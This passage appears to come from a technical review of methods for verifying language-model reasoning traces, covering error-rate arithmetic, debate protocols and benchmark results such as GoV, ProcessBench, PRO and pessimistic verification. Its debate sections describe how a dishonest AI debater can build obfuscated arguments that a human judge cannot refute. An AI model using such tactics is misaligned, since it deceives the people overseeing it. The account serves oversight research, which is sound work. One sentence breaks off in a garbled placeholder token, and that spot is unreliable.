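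A verdict of 0 or 1 is also hard to assign when the verifier is unsure. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) replaces it with a score between 0 and 1 for how reliably each derived claim follows from the claims before it. The paper notes that premises that are themselves uncertain are difficult to handle. However the errors are related, the chance that at least one step is faulty is at most the sum of the steps' individual chances. This bound is 40% for 20 steps at 2% each, but it reaches 100% for 50 such steps and so guarantees nothing.

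### How much time parallel checks save

A triangle of sums starts with eight numbers in a row. Each row below contains the sums of neighboring pairs from the row above, until one number is left. The triangle has 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28 additions in seven layers. If each check takes one round, a single verifier needs 28 rounds.

Sums in the same layer do not depend on each other, so seven verifiers can check one layer per round and finish in seven rounds. Conditional checks do not need results from the layers above, so 28 verifiers can finish in one round. Marking everything downstream of a failed sum then takes almost no time compared with a model call.

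That pass can mark many sums. An error in the middle sum of the first layer affects 15 later sums, including the final one, while an error in a corner affects only six. The layer-by-layer method could have stopped after the first seven checks. The conditional method runs all 28, but it also finds any other native errors further down.

The advantage shrinks with fewer verifiers. With four, checking layer by layer takes ten rounds, because each of the first three layers takes two, while conditional checks of all 28 steps take seven. The advantage also depends on the graph's shape. If the 28 steps form a chain, each relying on the one before, checking in order takes 28 rounds however many verifiers there are, while conditional checks take one round with 28 verifiers.

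Real checks vary in length, and each round lasts as long as its slowest check. Guo and colleagues' parallel run was about 2.4 times as fast as their sequential one, a much smaller speedup than the number of steps would allow.

### Error rates over many checks

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. Suppose a trace has 50 steps, all correct, and the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, all 50 steps pass with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so the pessimistic rule rejects about 40% of correct traces of this length.

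Repeating each check three times and rejecting a trace on any alarm catches more faulty steps but also rejects more correct traces. If one check misses a faulty step 30% of the time, three independent checks all miss it only 2.7% of the time. But if each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a correct 50-step trace passes all 150 checks with probability 0.99¹⁵⁰, or about 22%, so the verifier rejects 78% of such traces. A majority vote, which rejects a step only if at least two of its three checks raise an alarm, produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single check, but it misses far more faulty steps than rejecting on any alarm.

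| Rule for each step | Correct 50-step traces rejected | Faulty steps missed |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 39.5% | 30% |
| Three checks, any alarm rejects | 77.9% | 2.7% |
| Three checks, two alarms reject | 1.5% | 21.6% |

To keep the pessimistic rule with three checks and reject at most 5% of correct traces, the verifier would have to raise no more than about one false alarm in 2,900 checks.

False alarms can also make a verifier look better than it is. Suppose one of the 50 steps is faulty and the verifier checks each step once. It misses the fault 30% of the time but accepts the trace only 18% of the time, because in the other 12% it rejects the trace over a false alarm on another step. In those cases it is right to reject the trace but flags the wrong step, so a model that tries to repair the flagged step will change the wrong part of the trace.

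Barkallah and colleagues apply the pessimistic rule to complete runs of their method and explain that extra runs can only add reported errors. More runs therefore tend to find a larger share of the real errors, but the share of reports that are correct tends to fall. Before the runs are combined, a separate model filters each run's reports, keeping only the objections it judges serious enough to count. This can remove some false alarms, such as complaints about typos, but it may also remove a real error.

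#### When verifiers make the same mistakes

These figures assume independence, which is unlikely when one model repeats a check or when similar models share it. Suppose a verifier always misses the same 20% of faulty steps and misses a random 12.5% of the rest on each check. A single check still misses 30% overall, but three checks miss 20.2% rather than the 2.7% expected under independence, and more repeats can't lower the rate below 20%.

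Correlation between checks also affects how many correct traces are rejected. With 50 checks and an average false-alarm rate of 1%, that share can be anywhere from 1% to 50%. It is 1% if every check flags the same correct traces, perhaps because of an unusual style, and 50% if no correct trace is flagged more than once. Repeated checks with the same blind spots therefore catch fewer errors than the calculation for independent checks suggests, but they may also reject fewer correct traces.

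A verifier's weaknesses matter most when the model that wrote the reasoning shares them, because the errors that reach the verifier are then disproportionately ones it cannot detect. Guo and colleagues cite earlier findings that model judges fail to detect errors when they share weaknesses with the model they assess. Barkallah and colleagues rewrite the proof at the start of each run, so a mistake in one rewrite need not recur in the next. But the same model does all the rewriting and checking, so repeated runs may not make up for a gap in its knowledge.

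### Spot checks and probabilistically checkable proofs

If checking every step is impractical, a verifier might check a random sample, but this works badly for an ordinary trace. If one step in a 200-step trace is wrong, a sample of ten steps has a 5% chance of including it. The verifier would have to check 190 steps to raise that chance to 95%.

A formal proof can be encoded so that a verifier can check it by reading only a fixed number of randomly chosen symbols, however long the proof is. This result from complexity theory is called the PCP theorem, after probabilistically checkable proofs. The verifier always accepts a correct encoded proof, and it rejects any attempt to prove a false statement at least half the time. Repeating the test makes the chance of a wrong acceptance as small as desired.

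The code makes this possible by adding enough redundancy that any supposed proof of a false statement fails a large share of the possible spot checks. A reasoning trace lacks this property, since one wrong sign can ruin it and leave every other line intact. The encoding also starts from a proof that a program could check in full, so a trace in ordinary language would first have to be translated into a formal one.

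*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) studies what remains possible when a computation relies on human judgments. It models these judgments as an oracle, a black box that gives answers without revealing how it reached them. The paper cites a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no efficient method of this kind works for all such computations. Roughly, if the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

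They also found two cases that do work. In one, the oracle has a special algebraic structure, which nobody has shown human judgment to have. In the other, the computation is robust, so its result stays the same even if a small share of the answers are wrong. If the computation can tolerate errors in 1% of the answers, the verifier needs to check on the order of 100 of them, however many there are. Chen and colleagues suggest creating robustness by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with careless judgments, but it can't fix a proof that depends on a false lemma.

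### Obfuscated arguments

A verifier might get help finding the weak point instead of sampling steps at random. This is the idea behind debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems on problems too large to judge directly. One model splits its answer into subclaims, an opponent picks one to dispute, and the first model splits that one further. After a few rounds, the disputed claim is small enough for a human to judge. If the opponent can find the flaw, only one path through the argument needs checking.

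Barnes and Christiano found that an honest debater often cannot find the flaw in a dishonest debater's argument. Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. An efficient test shows that it is not prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but can't tell which without learning something about the factors. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest debater splits the chosen range again. Barnes and Christiano use the term "obfuscated argument" for an argument like this, which both sides know is flawed but neither can say where.

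Although a judge might learn to distrust this argument because factoring is famously hard, the researchers could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they studied, and saw no reliable way to tell them from honest ones. The debater's method is to pick a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argue for it, and repeat. If the answer is wrong, this soon produces several plausible false claims to build on.

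Honest arguments can be just as long as obfuscated ones. The researchers wrote out two honest ones, and each had about 30 claims with less than half of the argument expanded. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident in a claim for the honest side to win. Almost every claim the judge examines in an obfuscated argument is correct, compared with every claim in an honest one.

The researchers concluded that people can trust such an argument only if a random search would find a flaw when the argument is wrong, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to break it. They also pointed out that with enough computing power to check every step, the debaters could write out their full proofs and have a model read them. Methods that check every step of a trace take this approach. They avoid the random search, but a trace can still contain a step that no verifier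 can judge locally, such as "no prime factor below X".

#### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the opponent's task. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and its opponent, the estimator, only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim, and a human judgment decides the last round. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

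Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither model can identify it. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten parts again, the next estimate is off by about one point. The prover gets almost no reward, because it has to point to a mistake in the estimates and cannot find one.

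If an estimator gives false probabilities, an honest prover can beat it by following the largest error down to the human judgment. The possible reward grows each round, so catching the estimator at the end makes up for earlier losses. The proof assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and that the argument is stable. Stable means that if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the overall answer changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number that should be small.

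A majority vote with a clear margin is stable. If two thirds of the studies on a drug report that it works, about a sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong to change the majority, and ρ is 4. A deductive proof is as unstable as an argument can be. If a proof has ten steps that must all hold, an estimator can assign each step a 10% chance of being the only false one. By these estimates the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ is 10. The estimates would be the same for an honest prover whose ten steps are all true as for a dishonest prover with one false step.

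The method treats unstable arguments as failures even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice because a dishonest prover gains nothing from an unstable argument. They suggest that future systems might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and keep debate for less exact ones. The theorem is therefore of little direct use for mathematical traces.

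It has other limits. The guarantee is an average over many questions, not a promise about each one, and the estimator's strategy depends on the prover's. The bound on the estimator's computation contains a factor of 2³�qPLACEHOLDER

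## Tests on traces whose first error is known

The calculations above used made-up error rates. To measure real ones, researchers need traces with known errors, which either they planted or experts marked. The verifier then has to identify the first faulty step or accept the trace. Researchers usually test for the first error because annotators can reasonably disagree about whether later steps that build on it count as wrong.

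The usual score in these tests is called F1, like the score for extracted graphs, but it measures something different. It is the harmonic mean of the share of correct traces that the verifier accepts and the share of faulty traces in which it identifies the first wrong step. Rejecting a faulty trace because of a different step gets no credit. A verifier that accepts every trace or rejects every trace scores 0.

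### Graph of Verification

Fang and colleagues published Graph of Verification (GoV) in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026. The method prompts an existing model and needs no training. The user decides how large each checked unit is and how much earlier text the verifier sees with it. A unit can be a single operation, such as one addition, or a block, such as a paragraph or a lemma with its proof. If the whole trace is one block, GoV is a whole-trace check. The earlier text can be just the unit's premises or everything that has already passed verification. For tidy calculations, Fang and colleagues use small units and show the verifier only each unit's premises. For ordinary prose, they prefer paragraphs with all the earlier text, because a model extracting premises from prose can miss some.

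As published, GoV checks the units one at a time in topological order and stops at the first one it rejects. But the prompts in its tests contain only text that exists before checking starts, so no verdict changes a later prompt. A program could therefore send all the prompts at once and report the first rejection in topological order. It would reach the same result sooner, but would run extra checks on the steps after the error.

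One of the paper's examples is a school problem about Mario, who needs snowshoes for six dogs at $12 a pair. The solution counts 24 legs, states that each pair is for one leg, and gets $288. The verifier repeated and accepted the claim about pairs when it checked the whole trace, but identified the error when it judged that paragraph separately in GoV: a pair covers two legs, so Mario needs only 12 pairs.

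#### Number Triangle Summation

The triangle of sums in the previous section comes from a test that Fang and colleagues built for GoV. They generated 500 triangles for each of four values of N, the number of four-digit numbers in the first row. Each triangle had a 50% chance of containing one sum with a changed digit. In one example, 22,218 + 21,091 is given as 43,209 instead of 43,309, and the next row adds 43,209 correctly. GoV shows the verifier only one addition at a time.

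The table gives F1 scores for the whole-trace check, followed by those for GoV.

| Model | N = 2 (1 sum) | N = 4 (6 sums) | N = 6 (15 sums) | N = 8 (28 sums) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3 / 97.1 | 89.5 / 89.6 | 72.8 / 84.8 | 51.5 / 70.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97.1 / 99.0 | 94.2 / 95.1 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 62.9 / 86.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100.0 / 99.8 | 97.0 / 99.4 | 80.6 / 95.8 | 56.3 / 91.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 99.6 / 98.7 | 93.3 / 97.9 | 46.3 / 98.1 | 49.5 / 98.1 |

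With 28 sums, the largest model scored 98.1 when it checked them separately and 49.5 when it checked them all at once. The smallest model's score fell as the triangles grew, even when it checked one sum at a time. This fits the earlier calculation about false alarms, since accepting a correct triangle with 28 sums requires 28 correct verdicts.

GoV also generated much more text than the whole-trace check. In a cost comparison with the 32B model, it wrote about 2,800 tokens per triangle, compared with about 150 for the whole-trace check, and was more than nine times as expensive. The prompt for the whole-trace check included an instruction to examine every equation, and the model's answers looked as if it had, but Fang and colleagues concluded that this checking was not genuine. Some of GoV's advantage may therefore come from making the model do each sum.

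The test also suits checking in small units unusually well, because each addition can be judged on its own. If a trace copied a wrong number from the row above and then added it correctly, GoV's prompt would not give the verifier the information to detect the error. The scores do not reflect this weakness because the planted errors are all wrong results.

### ProcessBench

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests checkers on errors that nobody planted. Twelve open models solved problems from four collections, ranging from grade-school sums to olympiad mathematics. Experts with doctoral-level training then marked the first error in each solution, with a reference solution at hand. The researchers accepted a label once three annotators agreed and dropped the solution if no three out of five agreed, which removed about 30% of the material. This filtering made the remaining 3,400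 labels more reliable, but it also removed many of the traces that people find hardest to judge.

The solutions are short, averaging between five and nine steps in each of the four collections. In Omni-MATH, the hardest collection, 51.8% of the solutions with a correct final answer contained an error, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K, which consists of grade-school problems.

Fang and colleagues tested GoV on three of the collections. They treated each paragraph as a block, checked the blocks in the order of the text, and showed the verifier all the earlier paragraphs. No model had to extract a dependency graph. The results therefore support splitting a trace, but they provide little evidence about whether it helps to know which steps depend on which.

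| F1 score | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, whole trace | 59.8 | 49.4 | 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, PARC | 70.0 | 66.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GoV | 78.1 | 72.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, whole trace | 75.6 | 60.7 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, PARC | 74.1 | 66.5 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GoV | 80.3 | 75.2 | 62.2 |

The 32B model gained most on the olympiad problems and the 72B model on MATH. (The paper's text gives the 32B model's olympiad score as 62.2, but its table lists that score for the 72B model.) With GoV, the 32B model found the first error in 55.0% of the faulty olympiad solutions, up from 22.4%, but accepted 79.9% of the correct ones, down from 90.0%. Llama 3.3 70B did not gain on GSM8K, scoring 78.6 with and without GoV.

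Extra computation alone does not account for these gains. When Zheng and colleagues had the 32B model read each whole trace eight times and take a majority vote, its score on the olympiad problems rose only to 40.0.

GoV also beat PARC, which shows the verifier only a step's extracted premises. But PARC's code was not available, so Fang and colleagues took its scores from a rebuttal that PARC's developers had posted during peer review. The prompts and other details may therefore differ. A later comparison, described below, tested both methods on the GSM8K solutions with four models, and GoV scored higher with each. These solutions have few paragraphs, so showing the verifier all of them adds little distraction, while leaving out a needed premise can still cause an error.

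Both methods look less impressive next to a verifier that reasons at length before it answers. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini read each whole trace once and scored 93.2, 88.9 and 87.2 on the same three collections. It beat every GoV result, by more than 20 points on the olympiad problems. The models in Fang and colleagues' tests do not reason this way, so it is still unknown how much splitting would help one that does.

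### Evidence from the steps that follow

GoV hides everything after the unit it is checking. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that this can lead a verifier to blame the wrong step. One of their traces concerns a ten-year-old boy with type 1 diabetes. Step 2 commits to a cause without support. Steps 3 and 4 give a plausible description of the genes and immune cells involved. Step 5 then mentions "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. GoV passed step 2 and rejected step 5, where the mistake had become obvious.

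The method, Progression-aware Reasoning Origin (PRO), runs two checks on each block. The incoming check tests whether the problem and the earlier blocks support the block, and the outgoing check tests whether the block can serve as a valid basis for the next one. Let Iᵢ = 1 if block i passes the incoming check and 0 otherwise, and define Oᵢ the same way for the outgoing check. A verifier that uses only the incoming check stops at the first block with Iᵢ = 0. PRO also flags blocks with Iᵢ = 1 but Oᵢ = 0, which the paper calls a mismatch. The exposure point is the first block with either problem.

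The paper proves that no rule based on incoming evidence alone can always find the exposure point. The proof uses two traces in which every incoming check succeeds. In one, the first block fails its outgoing check, so the exposure point is block 1. In the other, every outgoing check also succeeds, so there is no exposure point. A rule that uses only the incoming results must give the same answer for both traces, so it is wrong about at least one.

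The theorem shows less about errors than it may seem to, because the exposure point is defined by outgoing evidence and a rule without that evidence was bound to fail. A mismatch also doesn't have to be an error. In Ana's sum, the price of the pens doesn't follow from the price of the notebooks, so on a strict reading a correct trace has O₁ = 0. And if every incoming check were right and every step passed, the induction in the previous section would already prove each step true. Outgoing evidence matters because real verifiers sometimes pass steps they should reject, and it provides a second chance to catch those steps.

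#### Refinement, repair and the final choice

PRO rechecks some failed transitions to separate real errors from harmless mismatches. When a block passes its incoming check but fails the outgoing one, a model splits this block and the next into finer steps and checks the transition again. If the finer steps fit together, PRO drops the alarm. If no alarm remains, it accepts the trace.

The first surviving alarm shows where the error became visible, which may be later than where it began. PRO therefore has a model read the whole trace and list up to five suspect blocks, including the one that raised the alarm. For each suspect, a model rewrites the block using the same earlier text and tests whether the new version passes both checks. A repair that removes the conflict counts as evidence against the original block. In a final call, the model uses the repairs, the position of the alarm and the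 full trace to select one block as the source.

Wang, Yang and colleagues removed these components in turn, using Qwen2.5-32B on the GSM8K solutions.

| Version of PRO | First error found | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 68.1% | 79.1 |
| Without outgoing checks | 58.9% | 69.3 |
| Without refinement | 50.7% | 64.5 |
| Without the final choice among suspects | 44.9% | 57.8 |
| Incoming checks only | 56.3% | 68.6 |

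Outgoing checks and refinement without the final choice did worse than incoming checks alone. One likely reason is that when a transition fails, the error may be in the second block, so the verifier marks a block too early. The outgoing checks helped only when a model could then review the whole trace and decide where the first error was. With this model, GoV also found 68.1% of the first errors, and its F1 score of 79.3 was slightly higher than PRO's.

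PRO did better than GoV on larger triangles. With Llama 3.3 70B, its lead grew from 3.5 points at N = 4 to 9.9 at N = 8, where it scored 56.5 against GoV's 46.6. The researchers attribute this to errors being able to travel further in larger triangles. But a wrong sum can be detected without looking at any of the later rows. A better explanation seems to be that PRO corrects its verifier's mistakes, which become more frequent as the number of checks grows.

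In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) give stronger support for looking ahead. They trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier to judge each step using the later steps and its own verdicts on the earlier ones. Removing the later steps lowered its average F1 score on ProcessBench from 72.3 to 56.3, but lowered its PRMBench score by only 1.3 points. In their analysis, the verifier blamed the wrong step in 37.6% of cases without the later steps and 15.7% with them. Much of this improvement came from exploratory steps that look flawed at first but turn out to be useful, so later text can prevent false alarms as well as expose hidden errors.

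A verifier can use later steps as context in parallel checks, because those steps are available as soon as the trace is complete. If it relies on its verdicts on earlier steps, it has to wait for them and so work through the trace in order.

### The same verifier on school problems and medical traces

Wang, Yang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV, PARC and whole-trace checks on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench, the easiest of its four collections, and on 450 medical traces. Half of the medical traces were unmodified, and half were corrupted copies with an error at a known step. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2, the newest of their four models, depended heavily on which traces were used. Each cell gives the share of correct traces accepted, then the share of faulty traces in which the method found the first error.

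| Method | GSM8K solutions | Medical traces |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 79.3% / 80.7% | 33.3% / 44.9% |
| PARC | 82.9% / 77.8% | 68.4% / 23.6% |
| GoV | 95.3% / 79.7% | 59.1% / 33.8% |
| PRO | 95.3% / 80.7% | 48.9% / 42.2% |

On the school problems, the newer model's whole-trace check found the first error about as often as GoV did. The difference was one percentage point, or two of the 207 faulty solutions. But the whole-trace check accepted only 153 of the 193 correct solutions, while GoV accepted 184. With the older Qwen2.5-32B, the whole-trace check accepted 98.4% of the correct solutions but found only 45.9% of the first errors, and GoV raised the second figure to 68.1%. Splitting the traces therefore reduced the newer model's wrong rejections and the older model's missed errors.

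The result for DeepSeek-V3.2 also differs from the earlier calculation, in which more checks meant more false alarms. That calculation assumed a fixed error rate per check. Here, checking one paragraph was evidently much less likely to raise a false alarm than reading the whole solution, enough to outweigh the larger number of checks.

PRO's F1 score on the school problems was 0.6 to 1.1 points higher than GoV's with three models and 0.2 points lower with the fourth. On the medical traces, it was 2 to 19 points higher with all four, but PRO also rejected more of the unmodified traces than GoV did.

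No method found the planted error in more than half of the corrupted medical traces with any model. The highest share, 44.9%, came from a whole-trace check that also rejected two thirds of the unmodified traces. Some of those rejections may have been justified, since an unmodified trace can contain a mistake. The ProcessBench finding about context did not carry over to these traces, where PARC, which uses minimal premises, had a higher F1 score than GoV with two of the four models.

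The corruption method for these traces comes from *MedPRMBench* (2026), which also tested the common concern that planted errors are easy to spot in text a model wrote. Across 6,500 corrupted chains, its specially trained verifier detected 69.1% of the faulty steps in chains that a model had written before the corruption, and 81.3% in the others. Four of six general models also did worse on the model-written chains, while two did slightly better. These results count against the concern, but they do not establish that planted errors resemble those that models make unprompted.

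### Longer traces and newer verifiers

ProcessBench solutions average fewer than ten steps, while a current reasoning model can write more than a hundred. The traces in DeltaBench, a test by He and colleagues, are closer to that length. The verifier must find every faulty section, and its F1 score combines precision and recall. The best model in early 2025, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8. Reasoning models had no advantage at the time, and o1-preview scored 27.0. Models were also worse at criticizing their own traces than those of other models, with a 36% drop for DeepSeek-R1.

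Newer models have improved less on these traces than one might expect. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Jury* that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.4 on DeltaBench's own measure, though with a different prompt. Uncertain labels may explain part of the shortfall, since experts often disagree about where an error occurs. Newer verifiers do well on shorter material. *Reasoning Jury* also uses Hard2Verify, a set of 200 olympiad solutions with about nine steps each. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 on balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of faulty steps flagged and the share of correct steps passed.

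Their own method runs checks in parallel without splitting the trace. Several models, or several copies of one model, independently read the whole trace and list the faulty steps. They then debate their findings, or another model merges the lists. On Hard2Verify, a panel of three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b reached a balanced F1 of 82.3, 13 points above the best single copy. On DeltaBench, the panel reached 61.5, compared with 58.4 for Claude Opus 4.6 and at most 55.7 for a single copy.

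Most of the gain came from pooling the reports. Combining all the lists did nearly as well as debate, and in two of six panels it did better. A majority vote on each step did much worse, catching only 38% to 63% of the faulty steps, because the readers seldom flagged the same step. Copies of one model evidently miss different errors on different readings, so repeating a check helps more here than it would if they always missed the same errors.

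Neither GoV nor PRO has been tested by its developers on traces as long as DeltaBench's, and GoV's preferred setting for prose would require a lot of computation at that length. The traces that Wang, Singh and colleagues collected from the model Nemotron 3 Super on problems from the 2026 AIME competition averaged about 13,000 tokens and 154 steps. A verifier that checked each step together with all the earlier ones would have to read about a million tokens per trace. Larger blocks would reduce this number, and so would a good dependency graph, because each check would need only a few premises. Results on ProcessBench give little indication of how useful such a graph would be on long traces, because all the earlier text in a ProcessBench trace fits easily into one prompt.

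Identifying the first error is harder than judging individual steps. On *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which uses traces from tool-using agents, Gemini 3 Flash labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but identified the first error only 65.8% of the time. The paper suggests that one early mistake makes many later steps wrong, which hides the original cause. On the visual puzzles of *PRISM-Bench* (2025), GPT-5 found the first error in 52.6% of traces when it had to answer directly.

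*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models locate their own first error more accurately in traces written as separate, structured thoughts than in free text, and that the difference grows with model size. The result depends on the accuracy of the reference labels, which came from three models, but it supports having the model mark the steps as it writes the trace rather than recovering them afterward.

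Some researchers now use the strongest models in place of human annotators. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra marked the errors in faulty traces. GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed 48 of the marked positions and confirmed 42. This audit covered only errors that GPT-6 Astra reported, so it cannot measure how many errors GPT-6 Astra missed. The two models may also make the same mistakes.

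### What a planted error leaves out

In the triangle test, the graph is complete, the starting numbers are right and the last sum is what the problem asks for, so a trace can fail only if a sum is wrong. The test measures how reliably a model judges single steps. It excludes global errors by design, so a verifier could score 100 without checking whether the argument covers every case or answers the question.

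Tests on ordinary prose have a related limitation, because they need an error position to score against. *ReasoningLens* (2026) plants its errors because natural errors in long traces are very unevenly spread over types. GPT-5.4 first removes traces that already contain mistakes, then chooses places for new ones and rewrites the text there, so each faulty trace contains an altered passage. The error in the solution to x² = 3x is a missing case, so there is no such passage to mark. An annotator could assign the missing case to step 3, but a verifier that noticed the gap while reading step 2 would then receive no credit.

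ProcessBench includes some errors of this kind. Its annotators counted missing conditions and missing justifications as errors, but they did not record each error's type, so readers cannot tell from the scores whether a method that finds 80% of all first errors finds 80% of the omissions or none of them.

DeltaBench does have labels for error types, and models did worst on strategy errors. DeepSeek-V3 had an F1 score of 36% on calculation errors and 23% on strategy errors. Omissions also appear in current traces. When Wang, Singh and colleagues ran a panel of four models on the AIME traces, incomplete case analysis was among the most common defects of rigor it reported, although no human confirmed those reports.

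PRO runs its final stage, which examines the whole trace, only after a local check has flagged an error. If all the local checks pass, as they can for x² = 3x, PRO accepts the trace. To measure how often this happens, a test would have to delete part of a trace instead of altering it. For example, it could remove one case, with all its steps, from a complete proof by cases and leave every other line unchanged.

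## Checking parts of a proof with the whole proof in view

Expert-graded proofs contain the errors that models make on their own, including missing cases, which nobody can introduce by altering a line. But grading takes so long that the test sets are small, and even experts overlook mistakes.

Two methods tested on such proofs, pessimistic verification and OSVERIFY, have a model examine one part of a proof at a time while showing it the entire proof. Neither builds a dependency graph, so their results give some evidence about the value of focusing on parts, but none about the value of knowing which step depends on which.

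### Hard2Verify

*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses 80 problems from ten recent competitions. Most of the problems require a proof rather than a short answer. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions, and the researchers kept 200. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, labeled all 1,860 steps. A solution took an average of 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and each went through three rounds of review. The annotators marked 42% of the steps as wrong, and only 42 of the 200 solutions had no wrong step.

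Accumulation errors count as wrong under the annotation guidelines, so to match these labels, a verifier that uses conditional checks must also mark as wrong every step that depends on a native error.

The guidelines also specify where to mark a missing case. If the proof as a whole omits a case, annotators mark the proof's last step. If the derivation of an intermediate result omits one, they mark the step that states the result and every later step that depends on it. In the solution to x² = 3x, they would mark step 3. Each omission is therefore tied to a step that a verifier can find, although the published scores do not separate omissions from other errors.

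Weak verifiers accepted almost every step. GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the correct steps but caught only 14% of the wrong ones, while GPT-5 passed 94% and caught 79%. In one wrong step, Claude Sonnet 4 split a number into an integer and a remainder, then considered only odd integers. The open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted the step, but the annotators rejected it because the even case was missing.

Taking a majority vote on each step across up to 16 quick readings hardly improved gpt-oss-20b's checking. Letting the model reason at length in a single reading raised its balanced F1 on steps from 59.7 to 70.9. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking steps is inherently sequential, so more thought about each step helps more than several rushed judgments. Another possible explanation is that majority voting discards errors that only a few readings catch.

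### Rejecting a proof on any alarm

*Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, replaces the majority vote with the pessimistic rule. It tests three ways of applying it:

- The simple form checks the whole proof several times in parallel.
- The vertical form cuts the proof into chunks with a fixed maximum number of lines and checks all the chunks in parallel.
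- The progressive form checks the whole proof first, then each half, then each quarter, and so on.

With n levels, the progressive form makes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1 checks. Three levels take up to seven checks in three rounds, because checks within a level can run in parallel but each level starts only after the previous one finishes. Checking stops at the first level a proof fails, so obvious errors take few checks to find. The method sets a minimum chunk size, so a short proof may need fewer checks.

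When the verifier checks a chunk, its prompt contains the problem, the whole proof and then the chunk, with an instruction to look for errors only in the chunk. The prompt for the whole proof also tells the verifier to check that the solution derives the conclusion the problem requires, but the chunk prompt does not. This instruction is the one most likely to expose the missing solution x = 0 in x² = 3x, yet the vertical form never gives it and the progressive form gives it only in the first check.

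The main test used IMO-GradingBench, a collection of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level proof problems. The researchers took 300 of them and counted a proof as correct only if it had earned all 7 points. GPT-5-mini's balanced F1, calculated over whole proofs rather than steps, was 0.780 with a single check and 0.849 with the three-level progressive form. With the progressive form, the model caught 84% of the faulty proofs instead of about 68%, but accepted 86% of the correct ones instead of 92%.

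The researchers also measured how many tokens each method used per proof. The counts below are in output tokens, with each input token counted as an eighth of an output token because input tokens are cheaper.

| Model | Method | Balanced F1 | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | One check | 0.78 | 2,976 | $0.0060 |
| GPT-5-mini | Twelve whole-proof checks | 0.87 | 35,676 | $0.0714 |
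| GPT-5-mini | Progressive, three levels | 0.85 | 7,147 | $0.0143 |
| Qwen3-30B | One check | 0.52 | 3,089 | $0.0013 |
| Qwen3-30B | Twelve whole-proof checks | 0.77 | 40,667 | $0.0175 |
| Qwen3-30B | Progressive, three levels | 0.79 | 11,680 | $0.0049 |

Twelve readings of the whole proof did about as well as the progressive form, slightly better with one model and slightly worse with the other. So the main benefit of splitting was that it used fewer tokens, and some of that saving came from stopping early. GPT-5-mini's twelve readings used twelve times the tokens of one, so all twelve were run even if the first had already found an error. Stopping at the first reported error would have reduced token use for the whole-proof readings too.

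Both forms also improved GPT-5-mini's scores more per token than raising its reasoning effort. This seems to conflict with Pandit and colleagues' finding that longer reasoning beat parallel readings, but they combined the readings by majority vote. On IMO-GradingBench, too, majority voting made almost no difference, while the pessimistic rule kept improving the score with more readings. The voting rule therefore looks like the better explanation, although one study scored single steps and the other whole proofs.

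A better verifier can also help a model improve its own work. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when it answered directly. When it revised its proofs using a verifier's feedback, it scored 17 points with twelve whole-proof checks and 22 with a four-level progressive check, which used about a quarter fewer tokens. But the competition has only six problems, and most of the gain over answering directly came from one of them.

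#### Errors that the graders had missed

The share of correct proofs accepted fell from 92% to 86%, which looks like a rise in false alarms. To check, the researchers examined objections that four models had raised to proofs with full marks.

| Model | Critical error | Minor error | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
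| Qwen3-30B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Half of GPT-5-mini's 20 objections identified critical errors that the graders had missed, and only four were nonsense. For Qwen3-30B, 18 of 20 were nonsense. The benchmark therefore understates how well strong verifiers do, but it is mostly right to count the weak verifier's objections as false alarms.

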